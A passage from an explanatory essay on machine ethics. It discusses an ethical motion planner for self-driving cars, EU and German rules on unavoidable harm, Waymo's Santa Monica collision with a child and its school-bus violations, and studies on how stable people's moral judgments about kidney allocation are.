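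Combining principles has also drawn criticism. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other, according to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. Opposition alone is not a serious defect, since the weights settle it. A worse problem is that the equality cost can make the planner prefer a path that puts one person at more risk without making anyone safer. Suppose there are two road users and two possible paths. The first path puts one user at a risk of 0.012 and the other at none, while the second puts both at 0.012. With equal weights, the Bayes and equality costs add up to 0.018 for the first path and 0.012 for the second. If the greatest possible harm is the same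 on both, the planner will choose the second path and endanger both people. Philosophers call this "levelling down". In this example, the planner avoids it only if equality has less than half the weight of the Bayes principle.

### What happened in the 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner on 2,000 driving scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for comparing motion planners. The scenarios are set on city streets, country roads and motorways in places including the United States, Europe and China. Some replay recorded traffic, and others are hand-made to be dangerous. The team compared the ethical planner with a selfish one that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. This was an outcome test in simulation, so the team could run all three planners through the same scenarios.

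Most risks were close to zero with every planner, so the researchers compared the 100 highest risks for each group. Taking risk into account lowered it for everyone. Replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one shifted some risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car's occupants. The occupants' risk stayed similar, while the risk to everyone outside the car was significantly lower. Pedestrians and cyclists benefited most, and their risk fell by more than the occupants' risk rose, but they still faced higher risks because a collision does them more harm. The paper shows these differences in charts, without percentages.

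The simulated crashes were less favourable to the ethical planner, with total harm to third parties about the same as with the selfish planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The crashes are still better evidence than the risk estimates. The ethical planner chose its paths by minimising estimated risks, and the researchers then graded it with the same kind of estimate, which partly guaranteed a good score.

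*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (Wei and Wang, 2023) reports harm figures from another run of 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios. It compares an "original" method, apparently the Munich planner, with Wei and Wang's version, which modifies the prediction network and adds a penalty for high total risk.

| | Original | Wei and Wang's version |
|---|---|---|
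| Scenarios completed | 70.70% | 77.95% |
| Harm to the car's occupants | 11.50 | 9.86 |
| Harm to third parties | 10.84 | 8.30 |
| Harm to pedestrians and cyclists (included in third parties) | 3.11 | 3.45 |
| Total harm | 22.35 | 18.16 |

The original planner failed to complete almost three scenarios in ten, so it is far from ready for the road. The new version cut total harm by 19% but increased harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 11%. Wei and Wang suggest that the cost term they added gave too much weight to total harm. That is plausible, but they changed the predictions at the same time, so the table can't show which change caused the increase. The increase is also only 0.34, and one person's harm in a single collision can reach 1, so one crash could account for it. Their comparison doesn't include a selfish planner, so it can't show how much the Munich principles helped pedestrians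 and cyclists.

### German and European rules on unavoidable harm

The German ethics commission published 20 guidelines for automated driving in 2017, including the ban on distinguishing between people by personal features. In Geisslinger's summary, cars should be designed so that dilemmas don't arise, and people take priority over animals and property. The commission also held that "human lives must not be counted against each other" and that bystanders must not be sacrificed. But it allowed designers to balance risks against one another, which Geisslinger calls remarkable.

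The EU's binding 2022 regulation on automated driving systems builds on a similar German law from 2021 on autonomous driving. According to Geisslinger, under the EU regulation, when an alternative risk to human life is unavoidable, the system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The regulation also forbids giving the protection of people outside the car lower priority than that of people inside, and requires the car to take road users' vulnerability into account when it tries to avoid or soften a collision.

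The Munich planner does well against the EU requirements. Its harm formula contains no age, sex or social status, and its separate injury curves reflect the vulnerability of pedestrians and cyclists. The basic cost function treats a person inside the car like anyone else. The selfish planner would fail because it gives no weight to people outside the car. The requirements also limit how far carmakers can let customers choose the weights. An expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended giving users a choice, and Geisslinger and colleagues designed the planner to allow it, but an owner could not lawfully put their own safety above everyone else's.

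The German commission's ban on counting lives is harder to meet. Suppose that a car with one occupant can't stop, and must seriously injure either one pedestrian or two others. The collisions are certain and nobody is to blame, so the risk is 1 for each person hit and 0 for everyone else. Hitting the one pedestrian has a Bayes cost of 0.25, against 0.5 for hitting the two, and an equality cost of 0.5 against 0.67. The maximin cost is 1 either way. The planner would therefore steer towards the one person under any set of positive weights. Its formula balances small risks in ordinary traffic, but amounts to counting people when the risks approach certainty, and it has no cutoff to prevent this. The four EU requirements that Geisslinger lists include no such ban, so the planner could comply with them and still break the commission's guideline.

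### How far to trust the results

The researchers chose the equal weights as an example for the test. They say the real weights and the maximum acceptable risk should come from a consensus among all road users. For the thesis, Geisslinger ran a survey called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment and used people's answers to set the weights. This again uses public opinion, as the Moral Machine did, but people choose between principles instead of victims. The thesis also cites an argument that designers should screen such preferences for bias and use them only as far as they agree with major ethical theories. That would guard against the prejudices found in the Moral Machine, but someone would still have to decide which theories to use.

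The harm estimates are rough. A car can't detect how many people are in another vehicle, where they are sitting or what safety equipment they have. Because the planner calculates one risk per road user, a full minibus apparently counts the same as a car with a lone driver, so the lowest total risk doesn't necessarily mean the fewest people hurt. The crash records were also biased, making impacts on the driver's side look more harmful than those on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger corrected this by treating the two sides alike. Injury curves fitted to American crashes may not suit Chinese or European traffic.

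The collision probabilities may be even less reliable. They reflect uncertainty about where other people will go, but not errors in the car's sensors or steering. When Tolksdorf and colleagues used the Munich prediction network, it often gave physically impossible predictions and was overconfident, especially about the next few moments. They substituted a simpler prediction whenever the network's output implied acceleration above a set limit. An overconfident network can make a near miss look almost perfectly safe, and changing the ethical weights can't correct that error.

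Other road users in the 2,000 scenarios followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. A real driver might brake to let the car in, or swerve when it came too close. So the simulation can include crashes that people would have avoided, and miss crashes that their reactions to the car would have caused. For the same reason, Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility principle out of the test, although one of their arguments for it is that it would discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. The test also didn't compare the planner with human drivers, so it can't show whether the planner would make roads safer than they are now.

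When the planner was published in February 2023, TUM (2023) said it had been validated only in simulation and that road tests on a research car called EDGAR would follow. In a thesis accepted in 2024, Geisslinger again evaluated the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios.

### Risk as other road users see it

When a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, it can surprise that driver even if its own sensors show a safe gap. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that planners, including the Munich one, overlook such differences because they estimate risk only from the car's point of view. They are right about uncertainty, since the Munich planner predicts what others will do but not how well others can predict the car. They go too far in claiming that it also ignores differences in severity, because its harm formula gives a cyclist and a car very different values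 for the same collision.

Their alternative calculates the collision risk for each pair twice, once as the car estimates it and once as the other road user would estimate it, given how predictable the car's movements are to them. An "egoistic" planner minimises the first risk, an "altruistic" planner minimises the second, and a "collective" planner minimises the average of the two. The researchers ran all three in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 taken from recorded traffic on an American highway. They repeated the altruistic and collective runs with low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car's movements.

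Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, with equal or lower total risk. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put the car at a great deal of risk but didn't reliably make others much safer than the collective planner did. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic planner turned left ahead of another vehicle, while the other two waited. Accounting for others' risk didn't always slow the car down. In one merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and dropped back to a larger gap when they couldn't.

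These percentages support the idea that a car can reduce other people's risk with a modest disadvantage to its occupants, but they come from a comparison with the egoistic planner, not the Munich one. The team also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at the same level for everyone in a scenario, because models that predict how others see a car are still at an early stage. The simulated drivers again followed fixed paths, so they couldn't swerve, which is part of the danger when a car in the blind spot startles a driver. The study therefore measured a reduction in estimated risk but didn't test whether making a car more predictable prevents crashes.

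## Waymo in Santa Monica and at school buses: judging a deployed car's caution

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities, among real people who react, make mistakes and get hurt. Outsiders can read the ethical weights in the Munich planner's formula, but they have to judge a Waymo mostly by what it does on the road.

Two episodes from the 2025–26 school year raised the question of how much caution a self-driving car owes to children who might step into the road, rather than how it should choose between victims. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymos repeatedly drove past stopped school buses without hitting anyone.

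### The collision of 23 January 2026

At about 8:30 on a Friday morning, a Waymo dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. The car, now empty, turned left into 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth, moved towards its front and quickly crossed the street through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and later reported minor injuries.

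This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The report draws on video from a school camera and from the car.

Two earlier accounts differ on where the girl came from. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own investigation five days after the crash. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* says she came from behind "a tall SUV". The Suburban fits both descriptions, since it stood between her and the approaching car, but the NTSB places it in a queue for the stop sign, with the girl's own car right behind it.

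That detail makes the crash look more foreseeable, because children get out of cars lined up beside a school at drop-off time. Even in NHTSA's version, though, the Waymo had plenty of warning, because other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

Only Waymo gives an impact speed. It says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB reports that the car came to rest almost immediately afterwards. This is consistent with Waymo's figure, since hard braking stops a car from 6 mph in about half a metre.

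Waymo also says that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If Waymo is right, its software made the collision much less severe. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so a collision at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

### The attentive driver in Waymo's model

Waymo says the 14 mph figure comes from "our peer-reviewed model" but doesn't name the model. It is probably NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a reference driver who is sober and already looking at the danger when it starts. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company uses NIEON.

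NIEON's most important setting is its response time. Some dangers are obvious at once, while others build up, as when a car drifts gradually into the next lane. The model calls the interval between the start and the end of this build-up the ramp-up time, and uses a straight line fitted to data from human drivers whose eyes were on the road:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time.

Suppose the intercept is 0.5 seconds and the slope is 0.8 (both invented). The response time is then 0.9 seconds for a danger that builds up over half a second, and 2.1 seconds for one that builds up over two seconds. Cutting the intercept by 0.2 seconds would make every response that much faster, which is roughly like choosing a faster percentile of the human population. Waymo uses a smaller intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, so its cars have to match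 a faster driver when the other person has no protection.

The NIEON model is better than any real driver in some ways. It never looks away from the road, and it tests braking alone, swerving left and swerving right before using whichever gives the best result, while a real driver gets only one attempt. Waymo's researchers put NIEON into reconstructions of fatal crashes, in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, and it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

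Before Waymo lets new software drive without a human, it runs the software and NIEON through the same simulated conflicts. Each conflict begins when another road user does something surprising. Many come from sensor data that Waymo recorded on a test track, sometimes with mannequins in place of pedestrians. Waymo groups the conflicts by type and by kind of road user. To pass, the software must do at least as well as NIEON in every group, and also across all vehicle conflicts combined and all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts combined.

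Doing "at least as well" as NIEON means having no more collisions and no more serious injury events. A collision with an adult pedestrian counts as a serious injury event if the predicted chance of an injury at level 3 or above, the level the Munich planner also uses, is at least 10%. For a child the threshold is 1.5%, because the injury model doesn't account for age and a car's front end is more dangerous to someone small. If NIEON has 30 collisions in one group of pedestrian conflicts, 8 of them serious, and the software has 25, 9 of them serious, the software fails despite having fewer collisions.

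The criterion allows the software to do worse than NIEON in individual scenarios, as long as it matches NIEON across the group as a whole. Waymo's claim about Santa Monica instead uses a reference driver to judge a single crash, so the details matter more. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that applying NIEON to some scenarios takes expert judgment. Here, somebody had to decide when the surprising event began. It could have been when the girl first became visible past the Suburban's bumper, or when it became clear that she wasn't going to stop.

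Waymo's post doesn't show the calculation. It gives two impact speeds but no response time, braking rate or distance for the human driver. Peer review of the model doesn't cover its use on this crash.

### Reaction time and approach speed

A rough reconstruction is possible with one assumption, that both the Waymo and the human would have braked at 7.5 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. The distance needed to slow from speed *v*₀ to speed *v*₁ at a deceleration *a* is

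*d* = (*v*₀² − *v*₁²) / 2*a*.

Slowing from 17 mph (7.60 m/s) to 6 mph (2.68 m/s) takes 3.37 metres, and slowing to 14 mph (6.26 m/s) takes 1.24 metres. The Waymo must therefore have started braking 2.13 metres earlier than the modelled human would have, a distance it covers in 0.28 seconds at 17 mph.

So Waymo's claim is effectively that its software responded about 0.28 seconds sooner than an attentive person would have, which is easy to believe of a computer. The gap depends on the braking rate, and would be 0.42 seconds with gentler braking at 5 m/s². The 14 mph impact speed also depends on when the human responds. It would have been about 12 mph if they had responded a tenth of a second earlier, and about 16 mph if a tenth later.

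The approach speed makes a bigger difference. Suppose the attentive human takes 1.00 second to respond and the Waymo 0.72 seconds. The human would then travel 7.60 metres before braking and 1.24 metres while braking, so the girl must have come into view 8.84 metres before the point of impact. The table shows what would have happened if she had appeared at the same distance from a slower car.

| Approach speed | Waymo (0.72 s) | Attentive human (1.00 s) |
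|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 1.0 m short | Hits her at 8 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops 3.1 m short | Stops 1.6 m short |

At 12 mph even the slower responder stops in time. This doesn't depend much on the invented response times, because with the same braking it holds for any human who takes longer than 0.30 seconds to respond, which is practically everyone. The result is still only probable, because a slower car would have reached the gap later, when the girl might have been somewhere else. She had already crossed most of the car's width when it hit her, so she might have been clear of it.

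Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objected to Waymo's claim soon after the crash. His *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* argues that models like NIEON measure how a car reacts once a child is visible, but not whether it should have been driving more carefully before that. He writes that a child appearing between vehicles outside a school is "not an exotic, unexpected event" but part of an ordinary Friday. The arithmetic supports his argument. Waymo's comparison appears to start both drivers at 17 mph, so it leaves out a careful driver who had already slowed to 12 mph. On these figures, that driver would have avoided the crash even with slower reflexes than the Waymo's.

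Koopman made a similar point in Axios' *Robot vs. human*. He observed that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records, and suggested that a careful driver might have avoided the street. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, called on Waymo to release the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

NHTSA is asking Koopman's question too. It is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to the posted speed limits. The limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The Waymo would have left that zone roughly two seconds before the impact. The NTSB doesn't give the car's speed inside the zone, so it may have obeyed both limits. But if it had stayed at 15 mph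 for another 12 metres, then on the same assumptions it would have stopped before reaching her.

### How much caution is enough?

Waymo has a reasonable defence. Its car was driving 8 mph below the limit, and nobody has shown that human drivers pass that queue more slowly. It is easier to choose a safe speed after learning where the child was. A car that slowed to a crawl beside every stopped vehicle would regularly hold up traffic and might tempt impatient drivers to overtake. Koopman's "careful and competent" driver has no numerical limits, so a carmaker can't design to that standard or show that it has met it. NIEON is at least specific enough that a car can fail it. Kusano and colleagues describe their test as one of several, alongside hazard analysis and simulations of ordinary driving, and limit it to conflicts that other people start.

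In its post, Waymo called the lower impact speed "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver". The lower speed is good evidence that the car brakes quickly, but not that 17 mph was the right speed, which is what the investigators want to know.

Testing caution would require a reference driver that chooses its own approach speed. Developers could record how fast drivers with good safety records pass a school at drop-off time and start the model at that speed, or they could model why people slow down. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Delft University of Technology and Waymo, provides some of what the second approach needs. Its simulated driver keeps predicting how the traffic might develop and picks a plan that balances progress against the danger of a crash. It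 favors plans with enough margin that a collision can always be avoided, and an earlier version dealt with uncertainty caused by blocked views.

The researchers compared this driver with human data in three conflicts: a car braking ahead, an oncoming car cutting across, and a car pulling out at a junction. They adjusted the model by hand to match people in the first two, then tested whether it generalised to the third. All three involve other vehicles in plain view. Someone would have to test such a model on hidden pedestrians before using it to estimate how fast a careful person would have driven down 24th Street.

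### Driving past school buses

A car's caution is easier to judge around school buses because the law specifies what drivers must do. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. It is therefore enough to check whether the car obeyed this rule, without comparing it to a reference driver.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident that got the regulator involved. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo came out of a side street towards the right side of a bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away down the other side. In Austin, the school district counted 19 similar violations that autumn. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*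 (2025) reports that in one of them, a Waymo passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). This is the most cautious option, and no test of the car's reactions can cover it. The same restriction in Santa Monica would have kept the car away from the school at 8:30 a.m.

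The cause was a conflict between stopping for school buses and not obstructing them. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do next. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions led the software to classify cars as obstructing the bus they had stopped for. The cars then moved on. The feature for not obstructing priority vehicles had been harmless until the predictions changed, so testing either part alone could easily have missed the problem.

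Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. Between 5 and 17 November they updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying still for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way. By then the fault had led to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. In December Waymo filed a recall, although the cars already had the new software. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told KSAT that the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

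### The wrong answer from Michigan

The violations continued. By 23 January 2026, the day of the Santa Monica crash, the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, and the NTSB opened an investigation, according to Education Week (2026).

One of them had a different cause. On 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee who can advise the car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

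The car had acted cautiously, but a human assistant gave it false information. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) doesn't explain the mistake. The November update could not have prevented it, because a rule about waiting for school buses doesn't help once the car has been told that no school bus is active. Referring hard cases to a person is a common safety measure, but it works only if that person sees enough of the scene and takes enough time to answer correctly. Waymo could have programmed the car to stay put whenever its sensors and the assistant disagreed, though the car would then have waited longer in cases where the assistant was right.

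Five human drivers also passed the bus. Three did so in the lane beside it before the assistant answered, a fourth overtook the stationary Waymo on its right, and the fifth followed the Waymo. The Waymo would have passed a test of whether it acted like the drivers around it, even though it and all five drivers broke the school-bus rule.

### Did the recall work?

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymos, an investigation of whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. Most of the school bus violations the agency had identified happened after Waymo said every car had the new software, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA will investigate what caused these later violations. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

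Even if most of the violations came after the fix, the weekly rate could have fallen, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, from mid-September 2025 until the fix was complete, while nearly a year had passed since the fix when the query opened. If there had been 10 violations before the fix and 20 after, for example, two-thirds would have come after it, but the rate would have dropped from 1.1 a week to 0.4. Violations in Austin also seem to have slowed, with 19 by late November and only four more by 23 January, though the Christmas holidays fell in between.

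The real numbers might settle this, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a report on the agency's filing RQ26006, says that NHTSA marked the totals as confidential. A lower rate would also not show that the fix was adequate. The fix was supposed to remove a specific fault, in which cars moved off to get out of a bus's way. If cars still do this, the recall failed. If they don't, and the later violations had another cause, such as wrong answers from remote assistants, the recall worked and Waymo has another problem to solve.

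Waymo's claim about citations is encouraging, although schools are closed for much of the summer and a citation requires someone to notice and report the violation. Austin's buses can carry cameras that catch drivers who ignore the stop arm, but a district without them would miss most violations.

### Why a good crash record doesn't settle the matter

Waymo's overall crash record is very good. According to NPR, the company claimed in December 2025 that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates. An independent study in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver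 Safety Bar* (2026). Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, possibly because police there record crashes differently.

Raw crash totals are much less informative. Waymo had put many more cars on the road in Los Angeles County when the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that its crashes there had risen from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, with 186 more by early October 2026. In 82 of the 186 crashes in 2026, the Waymo was standing still.

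Deaths are too rare for firm conclusions. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, a result called the **rule of three**.

If human driving results in one death per 100 million miles, a round figure close to the recent American average, Waymo would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better. A single death would raise the requirement to about 474 million. Even if its cars were twice as safe as people, they would have only a 22% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death.

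In July 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's total at over 100 million miles, growing by about two million a week. Even if that pace never rose, the total would have reached roughly 240 million by November 2026. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, and the Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them. If we exclude those crashes and assume there were no other fatal ones, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. That limit isn't below the human figure, which includes deaths in crashes where the driver wasn't at fault. A fair comparison would exclude such deaths on both sides.

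Driving 300 million miles at two million miles a week takes almost three years, and the software also changes during that time. One release introduced the school-bus fault, which became apparent within weeks. Miles driven on older software are therefore weak evidence about the current version.

To judge how well a car handles a rare moral choice, we need to know how often it has faced that choice. Suppose a Waymo meets a child hidden behind a vehicle near a school once every million miles. To show that it handles fewer than one in a hundred such encounters badly, Waymo would need 300 of them without a failure, which would take 300 million miles. A fleet could build an excellent record on ordinary streets long before then. In the Los Angeles data, the Santa Monica collision is one minor crash among 186, and the school-bus violations don't appear in crash data because nobody was hit.

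Kusano and colleagues group their simulated conflicts for a similar reason. Good overall results can hide bad ones in a particular kind of situation. The equivalent on the road would be to count how often Waymos meet a stopped school bus and how often they pass it illegally, then do the same for human drivers on the same streets. Waymo has at least some of this data. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often people pass school buses, but the recall report gives no rate for people or for Waymos. Peña says the updated cars are better than human drivers, while Koopman says the available data suggest they are perhaps ten times worse, but neither shows a calculation.

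## Kidney allocation studies: how steady human moral judgments are

Kidney allocation resembles triage because there are fewer kidneys than patients. But patients often wait years for a donated kidney, so the choice between them doesn't have to be made in a split second, as it might by a car or a roadside medic. Kidney allocation studies also provide unusually direct evidence on whether a person who faces the same dilemma twice will choose the same way, which the Moral Machine data can't show. If people choose differently the second time, a model that correctly predicts someone's choice one day can be wrong about the same choice the next.

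### Breaking ties with public priorities

A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Software finds swaps in which each donor gives to another pair's patient. Several sets of swaps may tie for the largest number of transplants, and the standard algorithm picks one arbitrarily. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the public's priorities to break these ties.

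In an online survey, 100 people first listed which characteristics an allocation policy ought and ought not to consider. Age was the most common choice for what it should consider, with 80 people in favour and 10 against, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Health-related habits and general health came next. Then 289 other people chose between pairs of fictional patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This gave eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs, and each participant judged every pair once.

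The researchers used the answers to give each type a score *s*, with the Bradley-Terry model:

P(*i* over *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

The young, healthy light drinker scored 1 and the same patient with skin cancer scored 0.236, so the model predicts that 81% of people would choose the healthy one (1/(1 + 0.236)). The old heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003.

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the arrangements that reach that number, it then picks the one with the highest total score. In 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, the standard and adapted algorithms each matched about 62% of pairs, but the adapted one matched the top-ranked type of patient nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked type. Almost all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood group O or the donor has AB.

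When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with almost equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the matches hardly changed. The order of the types therefore matters far more than the strength of the preference, so a slight preference can reduce a patient's chance of a match as much as a strong one. The researchers present the work as a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange without input from patients, donors and doctors. Participants also saw each pair only once, so the study didn't test whether they would have ranked the patients the same way a week later.

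### The same question up to 20 times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six scenarios appeared in every session, once each in the first study and twice each in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the list of features to make the repeats harder to notice. They analysed only the participants who answered at least 300 questions, which left 19 of 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

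They defined stability as the share of a person's answers that match that person's own more frequent choice. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. The second study used more detailed patients and had these results:

| Scenario | Split between the two patients | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy scenarios | At least 99% to 1% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| First hard scenario | 63% to 37% | 85.8% |
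| Second hard scenario | 53% to 47% | 86.4% |
| Third hard scenario | 72% to 28% | 87.9% |

People departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on the hard scenarios and almost never on the easy ones. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to each repeated scenario. In the first study, the three scenarios meant to be hard had stabilities of 90% to 95%. Pooling many people's answers, as in the Moral Machine study, would even out some of this inconsistency, but not reliably when the group is split 53 to 47.

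The best predictor of unstable answers was how close the decision was. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used those weights to score both patients. On the hard scenarios, the smaller the gap between the scores, the less stable the answers (a correlation of 0.43 between gap and stability). Haste doesn't seem to be the cause of the instability, since in the second hard scenario people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain it either, since the patients in one of the easy scenarios differed on all five features.

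This finding is slightly circular, because the repeated answers also helped to determine the weights. In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from the other scenarios, and again found that answers to close calls were less stable. This makes it harder to build a predictive moral model, because close calls are the most informative about how a person trades one consideration against another, yet a single answer to them is the least reliable.

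Both studies recruited members of the public who had nothing at stake. Doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently, or might change their answers for different reasons.

### How accurate can a predictor be?

Wavering limits the score that any model can achieve in an agreement test. Suppose a person facing a particular scenario gives their favoured answer with probability *p*, independently each time. Two answers agree if both are the favoured one or both are the other one, so the probability of agreement is

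*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = ½ [1 + √(2*A* − 1)].

If two answers agree 85% of the time, the probability *p* of giving the favoured answer is about 0.92. A predictor does best by always naming the favoured answer, which is right with probability *p*, so the consistency ceiling is about 92%.

The ceiling on prediction accuracy may be lower for a group of people. If 70% of them always give the same answer and the other 30% choose at random between two options, two answers from the same person agree 85% of the time on average (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5). The best possible predictor is also right 85% of the time, because it can predict the random answers only half the time. An agreement rate of 85% therefore puts the group's ceiling between 85% and 92%.

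The stability figures of Boerstler and colleagues need no conversion because they already estimate *p*. A stability of 86% means a ceiling of about 86%, although two answers from a person with that *p* would agree only 76% of the time. Even 86% is slightly too high, because chance inflates these figures. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would match their own more frequent answer about 59% of the time, not 50%.

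A model's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the ceiling for the same cases. The individual models in the second kidney study averaged 89% accuracy, which is higher than the ceiling on the hard scenarios, but most of their test cases were random pairs, many of them probably easy. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) made this comparison properly for ordinary survey questions, which people answered twice about four weeks apart. Noise accounted for 39% of the variation in how individuals departed from the average answer, so a predictor could have explained at most 61%. A language model given information about each person explained about 5%, far below the limit set by human inconsistency.

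The derivation holds only if the answers are independent. If people remember what they said last time, the formula gives too high a ceiling. Suppose a person with a *p* of 0.8 repeats the remembered answer half the time. Agreement rises from 68% to 84%, which implies a ceiling of 91%, although no predictor could average more than 80% on that person's first answers.

A lasting change of mind can have the opposite effect, making someone look less predictable than they are. Someone who chooses patient A throughout the first week and patient B throughout the second seems, overall, to choose at random. But a model updated on their recent answers would mispredict only around the switch.

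### Noise or a change of mind?

To tell these two apart, Keswani and colleagues analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. Participants changed their answers to repeated scenarios 6% to 20% of the time. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often that person's models made the same predictions.

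People's answers differed more between two sessions when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Random noise alone would produce as much disagreement after two days as after eight, so the increase suggests that some people's priorities really did shift. Such shifts don't always come from thinking the question over again.

People drifted in different ways. Those with stable answers came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or grown tired of 22-minute sessions of 60 dilemmas each. Another 55 people gave unstable answers while their fitted models stayed fairly steady, which looks more like noise around a complicated but settled way of choosing. The largest group, 153 people, were unstable in both their answers and their fitted models, and the weights they gave to different features kept shifting.

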